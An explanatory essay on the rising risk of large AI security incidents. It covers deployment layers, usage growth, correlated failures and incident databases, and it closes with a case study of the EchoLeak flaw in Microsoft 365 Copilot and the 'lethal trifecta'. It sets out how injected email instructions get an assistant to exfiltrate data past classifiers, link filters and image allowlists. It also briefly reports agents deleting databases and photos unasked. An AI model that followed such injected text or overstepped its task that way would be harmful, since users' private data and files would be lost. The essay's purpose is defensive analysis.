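# Why a major security incident involving a widely used AI model could become more likely, and what it would look like

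## How AI models are deployed and what counts as a major security incident

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a small number of other companies train these models and then deploy them, which means making them available to customers or staff, who provide the data and tools the models use. Early deployments were mostly chatbots that answered typed questions. In many 2026 deployments, the model also reads email and company files, runs programs and sends messages, so a security failure can spread to anything the model has access to. How much it can access depends more on the product built around the model than on the model itself.

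### The layers of a deployed product

In an example from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company using its language model GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. Different parties control the several layers of software and administration between the model and the customers.

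| Layer | What it consists of | Who controls it | What a repair involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network | The developer | Further training and a new version |
| Provider's service | Servers, accounts, usage limits, automated monitoring | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | A central change |
| Application | The chat window, standing instructions, and code that acts on the model's output | The company that wrote the application | A software update |
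| Connected data and tools | Mailboxes, files, databases, browsers, command lines | The owners of those systems and the administrators who grant access | Narrower permissions, or cancelled credentials |
| Organisation | Staff, rules and supervision | The deployer | Switching features off, or requiring human approval |

The credentials in the fourth row are usually access tokens, which let one program act in another on a user's behalf. An application that holds a token for a mailbox can open the mailbox without asking for the password again, and so can a thief who copies the token.

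Some layers are much easier to repair than others. OpenAI can alter its service within days, as it did in July 2026, when a new model brought in a surge of users. 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that the company cut how much text its coding agent could take in at once from 372,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 272,000, and withdrew an experimental setting for reasoning effort. Repairing a model is harder. Hoffmann explains that a known weakness may have no effective patch, or the patch may cost too much or make the model worse at other things. A defence against one attack often fails against others of the same class. The insurer in the example cannot retrain GPT-5, so it can only restrict what the chatbot can see and do, or turn it off.

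A single company sometimes holds most of the layers, as OpenAI does when it both develops and deploys ChatGPT. Newer products divide the work among more organizations. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced always-on agents called "dots", including specialist versions for accounting, marketing and legal work that an employer configures for its staff. Employers can connect these agents to Agent 365, a Microsoft product, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch event. Sixteen partner companies also began to let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions inside the partners' products. If an accounting agent leaks a ledger, the cause may lie with OpenAI, the employer or the maker of a connected product, and each sees only part of what happened.

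Employees can also give an agent more access themselves, unless an administrator prevents it. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a daily briefing that users can set up with one click in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. The briefing draws on the user's calendar and unread email.

### How many people use AI models and agents

ChatGPT is the largest AI product with a recent published count. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in February and 1.2 billion at the end of September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) for the September figure. The newest figures, from an OpenAI press briefing, are more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, as reported by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (3 December 2026), citing Bloomberg. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI put its monthly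 web visits and mobile sessions at six times those of the next largest AI app.

These counts exclude people who use the same models through other companies' products, as the insurer's customers do. These products connect to a model through an API, which lets outside software send text to the provider and receive the output. OpenAI's APIs were already processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute when ChatGPT had 900 million users. OpenAI says each research advance improves ChatGPT, its agents and the applications that outside developers build. A weakness in a shared model can likewise affect both OpenAI's own products and its customers' applications.

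The number of people using agents matters more for security than the number using chatbots. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts agents with conventional chatbots, which answer but do not act.

Use of agents has grown very quickly from a small base. Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026, by 董's account. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that it had more than 5 million by 2 June, and that about a fifth of them were office workers rather than software developers. OpenAI then added ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks. Together the two products passed 10 million weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT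 Work push accelerates* (2026), and 35 million by the end of September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) from 新浪网 (Sina). The same report says that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products.

Thirty-five million is about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly total, so most people who use AI have not yet given it much power to act. Those who have are giving it longer tasks and running several agents at once, which makes it harder to watch every step. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, found that over 10 percent of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

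### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Computer security specialists classify failures by which of three properties a system loses. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means nobody without permission can alter the data or change what the system does. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

Hoffmann cites AI examples of failures of secrecy and integrity. In the first, researchers found an attack that could make ChatGPT release parts of its training data, including phone numbers and home addresses. In the second, other researchers found flaws in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that could have let an attacker change its responses. Those changes could have affected more people than Copilot's users, because programmers copy an assistant's suggestions into software that other people run.

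In July 2026, traffic reached about twice its earlier peak in the 48 hours after the new model's release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that service might fluctuate. Demand had strained the service without any attack. Heavy demand, a faulty update or a power cut can cause an outage, and an outage at a model provider also stops any application that has no other model to fall back on.

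### Prompt injection

A language model takes in one stream of text and produces a continuation of it. When a customer types a question into the insurer's chatbot, the application combines it with the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that seem relevant, then sends the combined text to the model. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are in the same stream, and training makes a model likely to follow them but does not guarantee it. A language model has no equivalent of the separate slot in which a well-built database program keeps a customer's entry so that it never runs as a command.

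In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. The attack is indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a simple case. A user asks an agent to deal with the emails that came in overnight. The application fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input. One is from an attacker, and its wording steers the model towards the user's bank statements. If the attack works, the model next outputs a request to search the mailbox, and the application runs the search because the user granted mailbox access for this sort of task. A further output sends the statements to the attacker, a step specialists call exfiltration, meaning the movement of data out of a system without permission. The attacker needs only the user's email address,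 not a password or access to the user's computer.

Some writers use the term more broadly. Hoffmann, for example, includes jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get a model to break its provider's rules. The user is the attacker in jailbreaking but the victim in an indirect prompt injection, and victims often don't know that anything has happened.

OpenAI spreads its defences across the layers because no defence is reliable alone. The company trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, which it calls "a hard, open problem". It looks for new attacks by red teaming, or attacking its own systems. Automated monitors in the service look for known attacks, and OpenAI can update them faster than it can retrain a model. Some of its products run code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, and ask for the user's approval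 before a purchase. Users can keep an agent logged out of their accounts, and employers can disable features. Several of these measures only limit what an attacker gains when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

The last two defences are also the least convenient. For example, denying an agent access to a mailbox prevents it from leaking emails, but also from answering them.

### A working definition of a major security incident

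A major security incident is a failure of secrecy, integrity or availability that occurs through an AI model or its deployment and affects many organisations at once, disrupts an essential service or causes serious physical harm. This is a working definition; California and the European Union have their own legal definitions. A leak from several hundred companies would qualify even if nobody was physically harmed, as would an attack on a single hospital group that shut its emergency departments. The definition has no exact threshold for "many", so some cases require judgement.

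Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only where the AI system's behaviour leads directly to the damage. The working definition is looser because it includes the words "or its deployment". If a thief steals the access tokens that an AI product holds and uses them to empty its customers' databases, the deployment has failed, even though the model did nothing unusual.

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, and it does no harm by itself. Finding one in a live product in time to prevent serious damage is a near miss. The term also covers events such as an attack stopped partway through. Near misses show what is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often attackers succeed. Hoffmann reviewed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near harm from AI and other algorithms, and found that most of the recorded attacks on AI systems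 took place in experiments and caused no harm outside them.

Most ordinary data breaches fall outside the definition because AI plays no part in them, as when a criminal guesses a password and copies a customer list. Others involve an AI product but are excluded because they affect only one company, even though they may be very costly for that company.

Wrong answers can cause grave harm without a security incident. Hoffmann recounts that Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, and errors in it produced wrong results for more than 19 percent of them. The system was badly made, but nobody had tampered with it, stolen from it or knocked it offline. If an attacker had altered the calculation, the same cuts in care would have been a failure of integrity. The two cases can look identical from the outside, and investigators may need the system's logs to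 tell them apart.

### Four roles a model can play

In some incidents, the model is the target. The attacker wants to obtain something the model or its provider holds, such as training data, or to corrupt the model or make it unavailable. The provider has to do most of the repair.

An attacker can instead use a model to reach the accounts and data it can access, such as a user's mailbox. Indirect prompt injection and the theft of an AI product's access tokens both work this way. The damage depends on the permissions the deployer granted, so the deployer can reduce it in advance without the provider's help.

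An attacker who uses a model as a tool either has an account with the provider or runs a downloaded model privately. Microsoft and OpenAI have reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT in phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access) against defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency targets. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks. The victims of such an attack may not use AI at all, and changing their own AI products will not protect them. The provider can close the attacker's account but cannot stop the attacker from using a downloaded model.

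Finally, the model can be an unprompted actor. While pursuing a legitimate task, an agent does something harmful that nobody requested, such as entering a system it had no permission to enter. This role fits awkwardly into older classifications. Hoffmann divides AI harm into intentional and unintentional kinds, and the closest unintentional kind is AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and biased output. But an agent that breaks into a computer may not be making an error in the narrow sense, since the break-in may well help it finish the task. Bengio and colleagues' classification fits better, as it places loss of control among the malfunctions, next to unreliability.

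An AI model can play several roles in one incident. Hoffmann observes that attackers often target an AI system in order to misuse it. A criminal who defeats a model's safeguards has made the model a target, and can then use it as a tool against someone else.

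## The argument that faster and wider deployment raises the risk

In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, warned that the rush to bring AI products to market had made a "Hindenburg moment" very plausible. The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people and ending public confidence in airships. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he called AI promising but "not as rigorously tested as you would like it to be", and described the commercial pressure behind it as unbearable. He cited as evidence the surge of chatbots whose safeguards users can easily bypass.

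That warning concerns the technology as a whole. The argument about security incidents is narrower and rests on six premises:

- More people and organisations use AI models, and they give the models more access.
- No deployment has a zero chance of failure.
- Many deployments depend on the same model.
- Competition shortens testing.
- A larger user base attracts more attackers.
- Companies take a run of good luck for evidence of safety.

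Growing use of imperfect products, by itself, leads only to more failures, most of them small. A major incident also requires something that makes many deployments fail together, so the most important premise is that many deployments share the same models.

### Exposure and the failure rate

Exposure means the number of deployments that could fail and how much each can reach. According to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, 88 percent of surveyed firms use AI, and generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years. Headcounts like these can overstate exposure, as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They cite a study in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only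 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Working hours have since become a poor measure too, because one person can leave several agents running at once.

Plenty of evidence shows that deployments fail in ways testing did not reveal. Epic, a maker of hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew. More recent failures involve agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly review of new entries in the AI Incident Database, lists a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database while working in a test environment. Another agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs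 while organising a desktop.

Still, no technology is perfectly safe, and a chance of failure above zero may be too small to matter. A deployer can even rule out some failures by withholding access. The premise therefore gives the argument little support until somebody estimates the failure rate and how it is changing.

If N deployments each have a chance p of failing in a year, the expected number of failures is N × p. Wider deployment raises that number only if N grows by a larger factor than p falls. For example, 1,000 deployments with a yearly failure rate of 0.1 percent give one expected failure, and 10,000 at the same rate give ten. If the rate drops to 0.01 percent as deployments grow to 10,000, the expected number stays at one. If it drops to 0.005 percent, the expected number halves.

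OpenAI's agents had more than 35 times as many weekly users at the end of September 2026 as in February. If each user counts as one deployment, the chance of failure per user would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the expected number of failures constant. That is hard to achieve, although one fix to a shared product can lower the failure rate for every user on the same day.

### Independent failures and shared flaws

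Suppose that 1,000 deployments each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that a failure in one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The chance that none of them fails is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same model, and that one flaw in it has a 0.1 percent chance of making them all fail in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.001 × 1,000, which is again one. But the failures all come in the same year, which happens on average once in 1,000 years. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw.

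| | 1,000 independent deployments | 1,000 deployments with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | About 63 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

In this example, sharing a model doesn't change the average number of failures per year. It makes a year with no failures much more likely, but it also makes a year with ten or more about nine thousand times as likely. A major security incident usually harms many organisations at once, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that a shared system is safe.

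Real deployments fall somewhere between the two columns. An insurer's chatbot and a hospital's office assistant may run the same model with different instructions, data and permissions, so a flaw that leaks email from one may not affect the other. But deployments also share cloud services, login systems and the programs that connect products. If 50 widely used components each had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a widespread failure, and failed independently, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 5 percent.

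A further objection concerns the meaning of the 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty about how the future will unfold from uncertainty about a fact that more observation could settle. Their example of the second kind is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. A flaw in a model is partly similar, because the model either has it or does not, and red teaming may find it before an attacker does. A thousand organisations that share a model can also share the cost of searching it for flaws, which they could not do if each had its own.

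### Competition and testing

Outsiders can't easily check whether commercial pressure cuts testing short. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), compared the published test results of seven leading models. Most developers gave results on standard tests of ability, but only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the tests of safety and responsible behaviour that the report looked for. The average score on an index of developers' transparency also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. These figures are better evidence of secrecy than of haste because, as Stanford HAI points out, developers also run private evaluations and red teaming.

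Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race each other at the expense of safety. They cite steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and argue that these races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Self-driving cars are their main example of safety and commercial success going together. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures, although a handful of companies is a small sample.

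They also describe social media as an industry in which market pressure did not work. People can usually tell which company made a car that crashed, but the harms of social media are much harder to trace to a particular product, so companies have less to lose by neglecting them. AI security failures could resemble either case. Responsibility for a leak may be split among several companies, but many countries require a company that loses customers' data to disclose the loss, which gives customers somebody to hold responsible.

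### Attackers and a larger user base

An attack that works on a product with 100 million users is worth more effort to attackers than one that works on a product with 10,000. If popularity brings more attackers, the failure rate p rises along with the number of deployments N, so expected failures grow faster than deployments. With ten times as many deployments and twice the chance of failure in each, the expected number of failures is twenty times as high. Attackers also make failures less independent, because an attacker who finds a method that works on one customer will try it on others.

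The published cases partly support the premise that widely used AI systems attract attackers. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes Meta's AI support bot, which reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts. It also includes a much smaller target, a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok. A user of the social network X reportedly induced the trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. That bot was worth attacking because it controlled money, regardless of how many people used it.

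A popular product also gives outside researchers more reason to examine it, and its maker can afford a larger security team. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems and fix what they find before an attack. Google, for instance, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which look for faults by feeding a program large amounts of unexpected input. This argument is strongest for ordinary software bugs, which usually have a definite fix, and weaker for prompt injection, which has no complete fix.

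### The normalization of deviance

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argues that companies are getting used to a danger because it has not yet hurt them. Willison (2025) discusses his essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, in a piece with the same title. Rehberger says companies treat the output of language models as reliable and let it trigger actions with real consequences, although the models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Because this goes well most of the time, companies mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for proof of security and relax their guard or drop human checks.

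The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal between two segments of a booster rocket. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

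Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Months into reading the official inquiry's transcripts, she realised that they had acted within NASA's rules, as she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*. NASA had come to accept the danger in stages. When gas first damaged an O-ring, engineers ran tests, thought they understood the cause and went on flying. The damage recurred after several more launches, but a second O-ring held each time. NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of halting flights to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers could not observe the seals in flight, so they relied on inspecting them afterwards, and each safe return seemed to confirm that their repairs worked. When the cold weather came, they did not have enough data to persuade managers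 to wait.

Willison describes the idea as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. Ignoring protocols is closer to what Vaughan expected to find than to what she found. This matters for AI because a company could follow its own security policy at every step and still give an agent permissions that nobody would have approved at the start. It would only have to approve slightly wider permissions each time because the last change did no harm.

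A short safe record can also mislead people who reason carefully. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The best reply to Rehberger is that AI products have a much longer record. If people use an assistant billions of times without serious harm, the failure rate in ordinary use must be very low. This reply does not cover attacks, because attackers, unlike the cold weather that the shuttle's seals faced, search for the conditions that cause failure. A model that handles a billion ordinary emails correctly may fail on one that an attacker wrote for it.

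Vaughan's theory has a weakness as a means of prediction, because she chose a case that had already ended in disaster. Organisations that relax a standard without coming to harm are rarely studied in such detail. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is some evidence that the pattern recurs, though both disasters happened at NASA. In a later preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan, who worked with the board that investigated the Columbia accident, discusses the similar decisions that preceded it.

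### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against the idea that rapid progress in AI must lead to rapid growth in risk. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so. They argue that the risk comes mainly from deployment, which is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. When they reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as assessing criminal risk or pricing insurance, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones, and regulators often insist on this. If that is right, the failure rate falls before use expands, so the expected number of serious failures need not rise.

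A security failure can, however, start in a product that nobody regards as critical to safety. A hospital might spend years evaluating a diagnostic tool but switch on an email assistant in a week, and the mailboxes may hold patients' records. Agents have also advanced since Narayanan and Kapoor described unreliability as a major barrier to making them useful, and Codex users have begun to delegate day-long tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested tracking how quickly people adopt new applications. They had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks when they wrote, but the growth of office agents is at least a partial exception.

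Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Rehberger about how much a good record proves. They think reliable performance on small tasks justifies giving a system larger ones, while Rehberger thinks the same record leads companies to drop their checks. Both can be right if a record predicts a system's errors well but its response to attacks poorly. In that case, deployers should base access on attack tests as well as past performance.

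The two sides disagree less about shared systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that one agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". Each deletion in Atherton's list affected a single customer, but a faulty update to a very popular agent could cause similar deletions on millions of devices. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such concentration of control a bigger problem than AI accidents. They recommend decentralisation and measures that help society recover from failures of any kind.

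Providers can also limit a shared failure by releasing changes gradually. If a provider sends a faulty update to 1 percent of 1,000 deployments and notices the fault before continuing, ten deployments fail instead of all 1,000. This works when a fault appears quickly in ordinary use, but a flaw that causes no trouble until an attacker finds it can pass through every stage of the release.

Central control also helps with repairs. In July 2025 xAI released an update that relaxed the filters on its chatbot, Grok, which began producing antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler. Screenshots spread within hours, and the company removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies, according to Stanford HAI. The update had affected the whole service, but xAI could also stop the problem everywhere with a single change. A provider could respond to an attack in the same way, although this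 was not a security incident in the sense used here.

A fix within hours can end an outage or stop an agent from deleting more files, but it cannot recover data that a thief has already copied. Stopping a leak may also require suspending the service, which causes an outage for everyone who depends on it.

### What incident databases show

The number of recorded AI incidents has risen steeply. The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 233 for 2024, up 56.4 percent from 2023, and the 2026 edition gives 362 for 2025, up another 55 percent. According to the database's roundups, editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July 2026.

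Atherton warns against reading the entries as a measure of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what editors chose to research. About 15 of the 148 newest entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton saw reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched for earlier cases. Without those entries, the total would still be higher than in the previous quarter, but other entries were also late additions, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. The database also depends on journalism, and Hoffmann notes that journalists favour striking cases and subjects already under debate.

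Few of the entries are about security. In the newest batch, 27 entries involve scams and impersonation and 25 involve political manipulation, while agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse together account for 11. The nearest equivalent groups in the previous batch had 12 entries out of 109, so the counts don't show a rise, although several agent cases from late July missed the cutoff. Hoffmann links the general surge in incidents to wider deployment but finds only a weak relationship between a system's capabilities and the harm it has done, because many cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. The totals are therefore of little use for judging the risk from frontier models.

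The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second collection, *AIM* (2025), which is continuously updated and automatically finds news reports in many languages. Its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. By mid-September it held about 17,000 entries, but that total includes "hazards", which have not harmed anyone. One hazard is a speech in which Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of India's central bank, warned about the financial sector's dependence on a few technology providers. Another is a public disagreement about whether AI could undermine Bitcoin. The OECD also observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention while making up a smaller share of all AI news.

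Even an accurate count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more or less dangerous to use. If incidents rise by 55 percent while use doubles, the rate per use falls by more than a fifth, even though there are more incidents. A survey by Stanford and the consulting firm McKinsey comes closer to measuring a rate. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. The survey left out China and counted only incidents that organisations had noticed and were willing to report.

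### Forecasts of a major incident

Published forecasts rest mostly on historical analogy. *AI's 'SolarWinds Moment' Will Occur; It's Just a Matter of When* (Barlow, 2022) refers to an attack discovered in 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software that thousands of organisations installed. Barlow reasons from disasters that changed whole industries, such as the sinking of the Titanic and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. These examples are better evidence of what follows a disaster than of how likely one is. Wooldridge's "very plausible" is an expert's judgement about testing and commercial pressure, without a numerical estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor call their slower future the median outcome and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities.

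In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* (June 2025), Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, compares AI with railways and air travel. The first mass-casualty railway disaster came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive, and the first mass-casualty airline disaster came 11 years after the first passenger flight. Goedecke expects the first big disaster from a language model to involve an agent, because an agent can act without a person carrying out each step. He thinks the most likely case is that a government or company connects an agent to a system for debt recovery, healthcare or housing, and the agent wrongly pursues large numbers of people for debts, refuses them care or evicts them. That would not be a security incident unless it involved an attack or a breach.

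Goedecke doesn't give a probability or a date. Two cases are too few to support a prediction, though counting 11 and 17 years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would give 2033 and 2039. Years are also a poor unit for the comparison, because railways and airlines spread only as fast as companies could lay track and build aircraft, while ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in less than four years.

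## EchoLeak: stealing data through Microsoft's office assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An outsider could have used it to take confidential material from a company by emailing one employee, who would not have had to open the message. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, worked out the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, starting in April and finishing in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

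*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report, says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that draws only on published material, makes the weaker claim that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it. On either account, EchoLeak was a near miss. The flaw was also shared across customers, because it was in Copilot itself and not in one customer's settings. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

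### How one email could release private files

Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no information about any company's internal affairs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot therefore searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders who cannot type questions into a company's Copilot can still put text where it searches by emailing an employee.

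Suppose an attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee later asks Copilot about a confidential project. Copilot's search returns the project documents and also the attacker's email, because the email's wording seems relevant. The model now has both in the same input. If it follows the attacker's instructions, its answer includes the internet address of a picture, with some of the confidential text inside the address. The employee's browser loads pictures automatically, so it requests that address, which sends the text to the attacker's server. This is a zero-click attack, meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything beyond using the product normally.

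Only text in the model's input could leak this way. That included the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not copy a whole mailbox at once, and had to wait for the user to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email.

Microsoft had anticipated such attacks and had several defences. The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them away from the model. Aim Labs' email resembled ordinary business correspondence, and the classifier let it through. Ravia explains that good training examples are scarce and that an injection can have almost any topic, tone or phrasing.

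A second defence removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some link formats. A third allowed the Copilot page to load pictures only from listed sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch material from other addresses, so it could pass the data to the attacker. Copilot also normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email, but the model followed an instruction to leave that email out. The employee would have seen at most a broken picture.

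Layers of imperfect defences work best against an attacker who cannot learn from failure. Against such an attacker, if three filters each stop 90 percent of attacks and fail independently, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. Aim Labs, however, studied the defences and overcame them one at a time. The first version of its attack worked only if the employee clicked a link. The next required the employee to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and the last required neither step.

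As far as Aim Labs knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. A company could have limited the damage by giving Copilot less to search, but only Microsoft could remove the flaw. A criminal who found the flaw first could have emailed staff at thousands of companies, and leaks from several hundred would have met the working definition of a major security incident. The data stolen from each company would have varied, because it depended on what employees asked Copilot. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack could not have spread from mailbox to mailbox as self-copying instructions can.

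Ravia coins the term "LLM scope violation" for the underlying problem, in which text from outside an organisation makes a large language model (LLM) use data from inside it. He argues that precise names lead to precise defences. For example, programmers developed a specific protection against one type of memory error after they had distinguished it from related errors. Willison (2025), in his own *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, sees no need for the term. He writes that a dozen products had already leaked data in much the same way, always because a model cannot tell where the words in its input came from.

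### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a product is open to this kind of theft if it combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Copilot had all three, as did the 14 products and features in which he had seen similar attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

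The theft needs all three because the attacker has to get instructions into the assistant, have it find something worth taking and have it send that out. Removing any one of them stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful.

| Capability removed | Why the theft fails | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The model may follow the attacker's instructions, but it has nothing secret to send | Help with the user's own email, files and calendar |
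| Exposure to untrusted content | The attacker's instructions never reach the model | Summaries of web pages and of messages from outside the organisation |
| A way to send data out | The model may read the secret, but the secret stays inside the product | Live web browsing, sending messages, and pictures or links from other sites |

An office assistant is much less useful without access to private data or outside mail. Microsoft's repairs reportedly included options to exclude outside messages from some answers, but Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection from his blog, Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest capability to restrict without making the product much less useful. Most companies whose products he had seen leak data fixed the flaw by restricting that ability.

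The test covers only data theft. Even when an agent has no outside connection, an attacker's instructions can distort its answers or make it delete files if it has that ability. The test is also hard to apply because so many features can send data out, including web searches, links that the user clicks and, as EchoLeak showed, images. Users often create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different makers, and no single maker can check the whole setup.

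Willison considers stopping 95 percent of attacks a failing grade in web security. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who makes 20 different attempts against a filter that effective has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through.

Anthropic published more encouraging results in August 2026. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in "auto mode", where automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. None of 720 attempted injections succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and treating each scenario as one observation raises that limit to about 4 percent. Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that automated checks could catch every malicious software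 package a coding agent might install.

Requiring a person's approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic also reported a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request partway through each session hid a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

### Later flaws in ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok

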